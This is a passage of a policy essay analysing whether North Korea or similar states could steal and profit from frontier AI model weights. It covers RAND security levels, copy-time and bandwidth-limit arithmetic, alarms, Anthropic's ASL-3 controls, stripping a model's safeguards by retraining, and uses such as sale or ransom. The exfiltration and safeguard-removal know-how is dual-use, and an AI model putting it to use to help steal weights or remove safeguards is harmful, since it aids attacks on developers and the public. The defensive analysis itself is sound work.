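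Microsoft attributes the tampering to a North Korean group it calls Sapphire Sleet, according to CPO Magazine's *Axios Supply Chain Attack Hits OpenAI*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* puts the library's downloads at over 100 million a week and describes OpenAI as one of many organisations affected, so the hackers could have reached OpenAI without having any interest in AI. The incident still shows that North Korean code can enter a leading AI company through an ordinary developer tool, as it did at Binance in June.

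### Using a model without copying it

If Binance's account is right, the hackers only had to use its signing service, not copy its private keys. The comparable service at an AI company passes customers' questions to the model and sends back answers. A hacker who took over that service could use the model without paying, but would not get the weights.

Most people who work with a model need to run it, but few need to read the whole file of weights. RAND recommends that companies make use of this difference. A company can put a simple program between its staff and the weights that lets them do their work but makes copying hard. A thief would then have to break into the computers behind the program, or train another model on the original's answers to imitate it. This second method, called distillation, produces a different model with its own weights.

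This protection depends on guarding every copy. AI companies keep weights on computers used for training, research and serving customers, and sometimes run models on another organisation's machines. A thief needs to steal only one copy and can target the least protected, much as the Ronin hackers exploited a forgotten permission.

### How long copying takes

The signed messages that emptied Binance's wallets were tiny, whatever sums they moved. The weights of a frontier model are much bigger. RAND described them in 2024 as reaching terabytes, and expected them to grow. Developers rarely publish exact sizes, so take a hypothetical file of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is

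time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

| Speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |

These times assume the thief can use the full speed without interruption. Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes, and copying the file in that time would require about 13 gigabits a second. Large data centres often have much faster connections, so the file's size protects it only if the company limits how fast data can leave.

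Such a limit can be fairly strict because text takes up little space. At about six bytes a word, 2 terabytes would hold more than 300 billion English words. A service sending 500 words a day to each of 100 million users would need about a week to send that much. Images, video and ordinary office traffic would require a looser limit, so the limit works best on the computers that hold the weights, where a company can separate answers from other traffic.

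Limiting the connection speed gives staff time to respond to a theft, but only if they notice the traffic. At 10 megabits a second, copying the weights would take 18.5 days, slightly longer than the 17 days between the break-in at Safe and the Bybit theft. The hackers at Bangladesh Bank stayed in the network for more than ten months, long enough to finish copying at that speed.

### What an alarm can do

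If an alarm goes off while the weights are being copied, the company can disconnect the affected computers and leave the thief with only part of the file. Half of a model's weights probably won't run as a useful model, whereas half of Binance's coins would still have been worth half the money. A skilled thief might repair a nearly complete copy with further training, so it is important to stop the transfer early.

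An early alarm could not save most of Binance's money. Cutting a network connection should be easier than taking back control of a wallet. But it may interrupt service to customers, so staff who have seen many false alarms might hesitate to do it.

Once model weights have been copied, they are harder to take back than stolen cryptocurrency. Issuers could freeze part of the Binance money, but model weights have no issuer to disable them. Police could seize a server holding the stolen file, but the thief may already have made another copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The leaks show how hard it is to take weights back, but they apparently came from people who had been given access, not from hacking.

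An AI company might also never learn that its weights had been copied, because it would still have them. At Ronin, by contrast, a customer eventually discovered that the money was gone. Investigators of a weight theft would have no public ledger to follow, so they would depend on the company's records and on intelligence about the thief.

The hackers relied on speed once the thefts at Bybit and Binance began, but they could not do that when stealing weights over a limited connection. They would have to stay hidden until the last part of the file had left. At Bangladesh Bank, they wrote software to delay discovery, but only for a weekend. They would lose most of what they came for if the theft were noticed partway through, even though being named afterwards might do them little harm.

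### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can spend on one operation. It also sets out five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the matching category. The definitions of the attackers appear again in Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study:

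| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateur | one | several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | professional looking for easy targets | one | several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | crime syndicate, or an insider | ten | several months | $1 million |
| 4 | leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 | a year | $10 million |
| 5 | most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | years | $1 billion |

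The people and budgets in the level 3 row are those of a syndicate. An insider has much less money and expertise but starts with access to the company's systems.

Each level adds to the protections of the one before. At level 2, weights stay on servers, and the company monitors how many copies exist. Level 3 adds software that restricts copying, a requirement that more than one person approve sensitive access, and a programme to detect disloyal employees. At level 4, the company isolates the stored weights and limits the rate of outgoing data with hardware, which is harder to change remotely than software.

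RAND's definitions don't name any countries, and its 2024 study doesn't assign North Korea to a category. The study does mention North Korea as an example of a state that invests heavily in hacking, with alleged spending of $400 million to $800 million. That estimate comes from a 2015 news report about a defector's claims, so it is weak evidence of what North Korea can spend now.

The heists give a rough idea of North Korea's level. The Bybit and Binance break-ins took weeks or months, which would fit the time in the row for level 3. The staff may fit too, but no outsider knows how many people took part. North Korea also has several hacking groups and state protection, and a recent theft worth billions could easily cover the cost of a $10 million operation. It can probably mount the kind of attack that level 4 is meant to stop. Level 5 attackers also have expertise years ahead of what is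 publicly known, which the published accounts of the heists don't show.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. They identify 44 ways of stealing these, six of them new. An insight may fit in a short document or a conversation, so a limit on outgoing data would hardly slow its theft. It may be a more realistic target than the weights for an IT worker hired under a false name. However, a thief with an insight still needs the computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas someone with the weights can run the model without further research.

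### What Anthropic says it can withstand

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced stricter protection for its model weights in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* in May 2025. ASL-3 is the company's own label for a set of safeguards. The announcement describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and restrictions on what software employees' devices can run. Others are "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computers where the weights are stored and so make a large file harder to steal.

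The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the company met the standard if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers". The standard also covered states using broad, untargeted attacks, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic with new methods or a compromised employee. It would probably have covered the tampered Axios library as a broad attack. A months-long operation against Anthropic's engineers, like the one against Binance, could have fallen outside the standard.

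Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. An earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the policy's change log, the revision excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and sophisticated insiders in general. A North Korean who got a job at Anthropic under a false name would arguably be such an insider, even with modest skills. The standard is closest to RAND's level 3, which does include insiders.

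Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data would obstruct a state's hackers as well as other attackers. Anthropic excluded state hackers from its standard because it did not promise that these measures would be enough to stop them, but they would not necessarily succeed.

In its 2026 risk report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic admitted errors in several of its processes, including security. The company did not think the errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the same standard of care would be too low for more capable ones. By August, Anthropic had changed the weight-security appendix of its next report because of worries about what AI models could do in cyberattacks, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These are Anthropic's descriptions of its own defences, and its competitors may be better or worse protected.

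### Do the heists prove the skill?

The heists are good evidence that North Korean hackers could break into an AI company. They have deceived engineers at well-funded firms, moved from one computer to another and learned how unfamiliar systems worked. They also keep trying. RAND points out that its ratings describe a single attempt, so the risk from many attempts is higher. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, roughly the rate at Binance. In 58 independent attempts, the number Binance's count implies for 2026, the chance of at least one success would be

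1 − 0.98⁵⁸ ≈ 69%

This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. The company learns from those it catches, and the hackers learn from those that fail.

The heists are much weaker evidence that the hackers could get the weights out of a company's network. None of the four required copying terabytes of data past a system designed to detect it. The Sony attack shows that North Korean hackers could steal data in bulk in 2014, but a film studio's defences then are a poor guide to an AI company's today. North Korea might also assign the theft to a different group from the one that robbed Binance, because it has separate units for espionage.

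AI companies also have an advantage over exchanges. Binance had to make outgoing transfers as part of its business, but an AI company seldom needs to send its weights anywhere and can restrict when it does. But its researchers need to work with the models, which makes it tempting to relax controls that slow them down, and RAND found broad agreement among its experts that insiders are a significant risk.

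Skill is also becoming a less reliable measure of who can carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If so, an operation may now need fewer people than RAND estimated in 2024. North Korea would benefit less than an amateur would, because it already has trained hackers, but AI could let them attack more companies at once, although defenders can use AI too.

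The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that North Korea has not tried. RAND's government experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An AI company that stopped an intruder early might never learn what the intruder wanted, and a company whose weights were copied might not know it.

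## What stolen AI weights would be worth to North Korea or a state like it

A thief can buy goods with stolen ether as soon as a broker accepts it, but has to find a use for stolen weights before gaining anything from them. North Korea could run the model to help its hackers, give it to the army and the security services, sell a copy to another state, or demand a ransom from the developer. Evidence exists of how the country already uses AI, but no theft of a frontier model has become public, so estimates of what a stolen one would add have to rely on reasoning.

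### Running a stolen model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The minimum number of chips is

chips = size of the weights ÷ memory per chip

The table uses the same hypothetical 2-terabyte file as the copying times above. Compression stores each number less precisely, which makes the model somewhat worse.

| Type of chip | Chips for the full file | Chips if compressed to a quarter |
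|---|---|---|
| data-centre chip, 80 gigabytes | 25 | 7 |
| high-end gaming card, 24 gigabytes | 84 | 21 |
| older gaming card, 8 gigabytes | 250 | 63 |

In practice the thief would need more chips, because they also have to hold the text the model is working on. Gaming cards exchange data slowly, so a model spread over 250 of them would be barely usable. But 25 data-centre chips fit in four servers. Even at a smuggler's price of $100,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million, roughly a thousandth of what North Korea might keep from Binance.

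Stealing the weights lets a thief skip training, the most expensive step. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's 2024 study of weight security, gave estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Training costs were still rising quickly. A thief would also need some engineers and might have to work out the model's exact architecture, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of training.

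He is probably right about running one copy for a small group of users. But a state that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once would also need a large data centre, which it would not get by stealing the weights.

### North Korea's chips and specialists

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for AI in its military, surveillance and hacking, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. The institute had earlier found North Korean AI research running on a banned Nvidia gaming card, crypto.news reported. North Korea can't easily make replacements. South Korean authorities had observed only three semiconductor plants operating there, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

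None of these reports describes North Korea having a stock of modern data-centre chips, but it might still obtain a few dozen through its neighbours. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes smuggling to both China and Russia. It is a guess that any of these chips have gone on to North Korea.

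North Korea could also rent computers abroad through shell companies, a possibility 38 North raised in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. Rented computers would be better suited to ordinary AI work than to running a stolen model, because the weights would be on someone else's machines, where the owner or the police might find them.

The regime has started to train AI specialists. In 2025 it reportedly opened Research Center 227, an AI unit inside the RGB with about 90 computer experts. This account rests mainly on one security company and one news outlet with sources inside the country, according to the pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76 in *The Offline Turn*. In October 2026 the Russian and North Korean education chiefs agreed to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*). However, The Moscow Times reported in 2025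 that Russia might struggle to give much help.

North Korea's first known chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, appeared at a Pyongyang exhibition the same month. According to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), analysts at 38 North think it probably runs on a downloadable American or Chinese model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. They also think the country's lack of large data centres could hamper its use of the most advanced models.

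### Hackers with models on their own server

The best evidence that North Korean hackers run AI models themselves comes from the South Korean security company Genians. It spent months studying a server used by Kimsuky, an RGB group that mostly spies on diplomats and policy experts. In August 2026 it reported finding traces of three programs for running downloadable models on a user's own computer. The hackers had also set up a database that lets a model search a collection of documents and gathered software for building AI agents.

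The hackers seem to have been learning about AI, since the server held Korean tutorials on it but no large training datasets or altered models. This matters for stolen weights because a thief who wants to remove a model's safeguards has to train it further, which Nevo considers feasible. According to cyberwarrior76, nobody has publicly caught North Korean hackers doing this. The method is widely known, though, and Research Center 227 could presumably learn it.

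Genians also recovered a typed request to search some material for wallet passwords and Gmail details, which said "Please do not do it haphazardly." The request is part of cyberwarrior76's case that the group now uses AI to sort stolen data. Genians is more cautious because it could not confirm that anyone had sent the request to an AI service. Genians' account of the server also lacks independent confirmation.

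Later in August the group was using an AI agent to mass-produce documents meant to trick victims into opening malicious files. It was far from making full use of the models it already had. Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys* reports that some of the documents still contained "(temporary value)" where a figure should have been.

### The free and paid alternatives

The value of stolen weights to North Korea depends on their advantage over what it can get without stealing them. Anyone can download models that are some months behind the best ones. Hackers can also use false names to pay for access to the best models.

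| | Stolen frontier weights | Downloadable model | Paid access under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | the best when stolen, then ageing | some months behind, with free replacements | the best, kept up to date |
| Who can read the requests | only the thief | only the user | the developer |
| Can the developer cut off access? | no | no | yes |
| Computers needed | several servers | one computer or more | almost none |

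Kimsuky used both alternatives: the models on its server and ChatGPT, which it asked how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software. AI companies ban hackers' accounts when they find them, but cyberwarrior76 argues that hackers open new ones faster than the companies ban them.

Chinese companies have shown how much can be gained from paid access to American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accused six of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using answers from American models to train their own. The companies disguised their requests partly by using a grey market of intermediaries. North Korean hackers could buy access from similar intermediaries, but they would still lack the chips to train models on that scale.

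Stolen weights would give a state like North Korea a narrow advantage. It could use the most capable AI in complete privacy, but only until downloadable models caught up. That could take longer if it stole a model the developer had not released.

People disagree about how fast stolen weights lose their value. Nevo said in 2024 that theft might give a country years of advantage. That now looks too long for a country that only wants to use good models, because downloadable models follow closely behind the best ones. He also argued, more convincingly, that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. The danger from hacking partly fades, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older one exploits.

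### Better thefts

North Korea's most obvious use for a stolen model would be to steal more money, and AI already helps its hackers do this. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group used AI-assisted deception to attack cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, and spread malware through AI coding assistants. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that AI is believed to have helped the Binance thieves, although Binance did not list AI among the thieves' techniques.

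Most of the documented benefit of AI has gone to less skilled hackers. In one case, which cyberwarrior76 cites from the security company Expel, people who could not write code without AI took about $12 million in three months, and they didn't need stolen weights to do it. A frontier model would add more for the most skilled hackers, for instance by finding unknown flaws in an exchange's software. As of February 2026, Google's analysts had seen no such breakthrough by state hackers, but models have improved since.

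A rough calculation shows what the advantage might be worth. If it shrinks steadily to nothing as downloadable models catch up, then

total advantage = monthly advantage at the start × months until they catch up ÷ 2

Suppose the hackers would steal $2 billion a year ($167 million a month) with a downloadable model, about what they took in 2025. The percentages are invented.

| Extra theft at the start | Caught up in 6 months | Caught up in 12 months |
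|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $100 million |
| 50% | $250 million | $500 million |
| 100% | $500 million | $1 billion |

These sums do not subtract frozen funds or brokers' discounts. They also assume the hackers start using the model immediately. If they needed three of the six months to get it running, they would lose three quarters of the value, because they would miss the months when the lead was largest.

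### Selling a copy

A sale would require a buyer who can run the model, wants it enough to pay and accepts the risk of holding it. China and Russia are the obvious candidates, but there is no public sign that either has offered to buy a stolen model.

A buyer would first want proof that the weights were genuine. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers of information cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and then no longer need to pay. North Korea could let a buyer question the stolen model without handing over the file, but a swindler could fake this by passing the questions to the developer's paid service. The buyer would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the weights and that North Korea would not sell them again.

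The price of stolen weights is limited because a Chinese company can instead use distillation, wait for its own next model, or leave the theft to the Chinese state's hackers. If the weights sold for $200 million, Nevo's figure for training Gemini Ultra, the sale would bring in 6% to 11% of what North Korea might keep from a Binance heist. A current frontier model would probably be worth more, but it is hard to see why a buyer with alternatives would pay its full training cost.

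Russia has fewer leading AI companies and may need foreign models more. It already trades weapons with North Korea, so it could pay in oil or military equipment, which no stablecoin issuer can freeze. That makes Russia the more plausible customer, if it has enough chips to run the model at a useful scale.

### Holding the developer to ransom

38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) says that some IT workers have permission to steal intellectual property and that extortion sometimes follows. It describes one worker who used an AI model to answer questions during an interview with an AI-focused organisation and heard that day from about 20 other companies offering AI jobs. This example comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so outsiders cannot check it.

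North Korea could demand a ransom for not publishing a frontier model's weights. Publication would badly hurt the developer, which could no longer charge for exclusive access to the model. But the developer would have little reason to trust that paying would prevent it, because North Korea could keep a copy and ask for more. The demand would also reveal a theft that the company might never have noticed.

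Attribution would do more damage to an extortion attempt than to a cryptocurrency theft. An American company that paid North Korea would risk breaking sanctions, so being named could end the negotiations. The hackers could pose as ordinary criminals, but a company facing a demand this large would call in investigators who know North Korean methods, so extortion looks better suited to smaller secrets from smaller firms.

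### Weapons and the police

While watching a test of exploding drones in March 2025, Kim Jong Un said that unmanned equipment and AI should come first in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. A drone needs a target-recognition program small enough to run on a cheap chip, and a huge language model wouldn't fit.

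A frontier model could be more useful to weapons designers. They could ask it to write software, check calculations or explain foreign research, and a few servers would be enough for a few hundred engineers. Paid access would be unsuitable because they would hardly want to send missile plans to an American company. But a downloadable model offers the same secrecy as a stolen one, so the stolen model would again be worth only its advantage over the downloadable one.

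The security services could use a model to search intercepted messages. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that recent state media treat AI mainly as a way to strengthen the state's control. If so, the regime would not want to give an American model to the public. Fountain of Wisdom already warns its users not to ask about politics, and a filter appears to check each question before it is answered.

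These uses produce no revenue, so their value is hard to compare with the money stolen in a bank robbery. A regime that spends heavily on weapons might value a better missile design at far more than any buyer would pay for the weights.

### The calculation with weights in place of coins

The next table applies the earlier inequality to a theft of weights and compares it with the cryptocurrency example. The chance of success is lower for weights because the file is so large, and the chance of being named is lower because no public ledger records the theft. All the figures are invented, though the $250 million comes from the table of better thefts.

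| | Coins | Weights, used for better thefts | Weights, sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Value if it succeeds | $2 billion | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Expected proceeds | $200 million | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| Operating cost | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of being named | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Penalty needed to stop it | $180 million | none | $60 million |

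On these figures, a regime interested only in money should keep robbing exchanges. It would not try to steal weights to improve its thefts, even if nobody punished it. That could change if it could sell the weights for a very high price, or if it could both sell them and use them for thefts. Doing both would raise the penalty needed to deter it to $85 million.

The result changes if the hackers are already inside an AI company for another reason, perhaps through a tampered software library. If copying the weights then added only $2 million to their costs, even the $12.5 million use would be worth attempting unless the penalty exceeded $21 million. North Korea therefore seems more likely to take weights when it already has access than to plan a year-long campaign for them. This would fit 38 North's description of an opportunistic state that prefers the easiest path and sometimes gives its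 IT workers tasks at short notice.

### Would a government hit back harder?

After the Binance theft, President Trump offered talks. There are reasons to expect a sharper reaction to the theft of a frontier model. Unlike Binance, the victim would probably be an American company, and officials already describe copying American models as a threat to the country's technological lead. If the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, every month of delay in responding would carry a risk.

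North Korea would also need chips to run a stolen model, and the United States might locate and sabotage the few servers that could run it. North Korea could then lose the use of the model, a penalty that holders of bitcoin don't face.

Governments have usually responded mildly to the theft of secrets, treating it as espionage, which they practise themselves. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into more than 200 organisations, including the Pentagon. The United States responded in April 2021 by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. The September advisory on distillation was milder still. It named the Chinese companies and explained how American ones could protect themselves.

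The United States might also be unsure whether anyone had copied the weights, or find that the servers were in China. A harsher response than after Binance is likely enough that North Korea would have to consider it, but the SolarWinds case suggests that the response could still be fairly small. A better reason to doubt that North Korea will try to steal the weights is that its prospects of profiting from them are weak.

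### States with less and more to lose

A similar state would have to expect little extra punishment, have hackers skilled enough to steal the weights, and be able to use them.

| State | What it could still lose | How well it could use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | trade with China, arms sales to Russia | a few users, if it can get the chips |
| Iran | oil exports | probably on a modest scale |
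| Russia | energy exports, mainly to Asia | better, with more engineers and smuggled chips |
| China | a vast export trade | best, with leading AI companies and many more chips |

North Korea's trade with China reached $325.8 million in April 2026, the highest month in eight years, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2026). A year at that rate would come to $3.9 billion, about 2.6 times the roughly $1.5 billion that North Korean hackers stole from Bybit in February 2025.

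Iran and Russia resemble North Korea only in part. Both are under heavy Western sanctions, so another accusation from Washington would do them little further harm, but both depend on oil customers who could buy elsewhere. Russia is the more worrying of the two. Nevo says its SolarWinds hackers had undetected access for about 14 months, and that patience would help them copy a large file slowly. North Korea has shown less patience since the Bangladesh Bank heist.

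China could gain the most. Its companies could study the stolen model, improve it and serve it to millions of people. China also has far more trade to lose than North Korea, which ought to make it more careful about being named as the thief, but it can retaliate. In September 2026 it threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. If Washington is afraid to impose a large penalty on China, the threat of one may deter it no better than small penalties deter North Korea. China's stronger reason to hold back is that distillation already gives its companies much of what they want at a lower risk.

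Any of these states with capable hackers might succeed. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that security reviews put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. The report relies on two unnamed people for the rating, though it is close to what Anthropic said of its own protection in 2025.

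### Stealing for somebody else

North Korea could hardly use stolen weights at full scale, but a state with more to lose could pay it to steal them and take the blame. Suppose China would lose $20 billion in trade if investigators named it as the thief, and the chance of that was 50% if it used its own hackers but only 5% if it used North Korea's. Hiring North Korea would cut China's expected loss from $10 billion to $1 billion.

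But even $1 billion is a lot to risk when distillation is available. The sponsor would also have to trust North Korea, which would surely keep a copy of the weights. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports that North Korean diplomats now gather intelligence in Russia and China as well as in Europe, looking for anything that could help North Korean industry. China and Russia also have their own experienced hackers, whom they can supervise.

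Russia has closer relations with Pyongyang than China does and less Western trade left to protect, so it would gain less from having North Korea take the blame for a theft. The arrangement makes the most sense for China, although China also needs it least. No public evidence shows that either country has commissioned North Korea to steal AI weights, and an agreement on student exchanges does not imply it.
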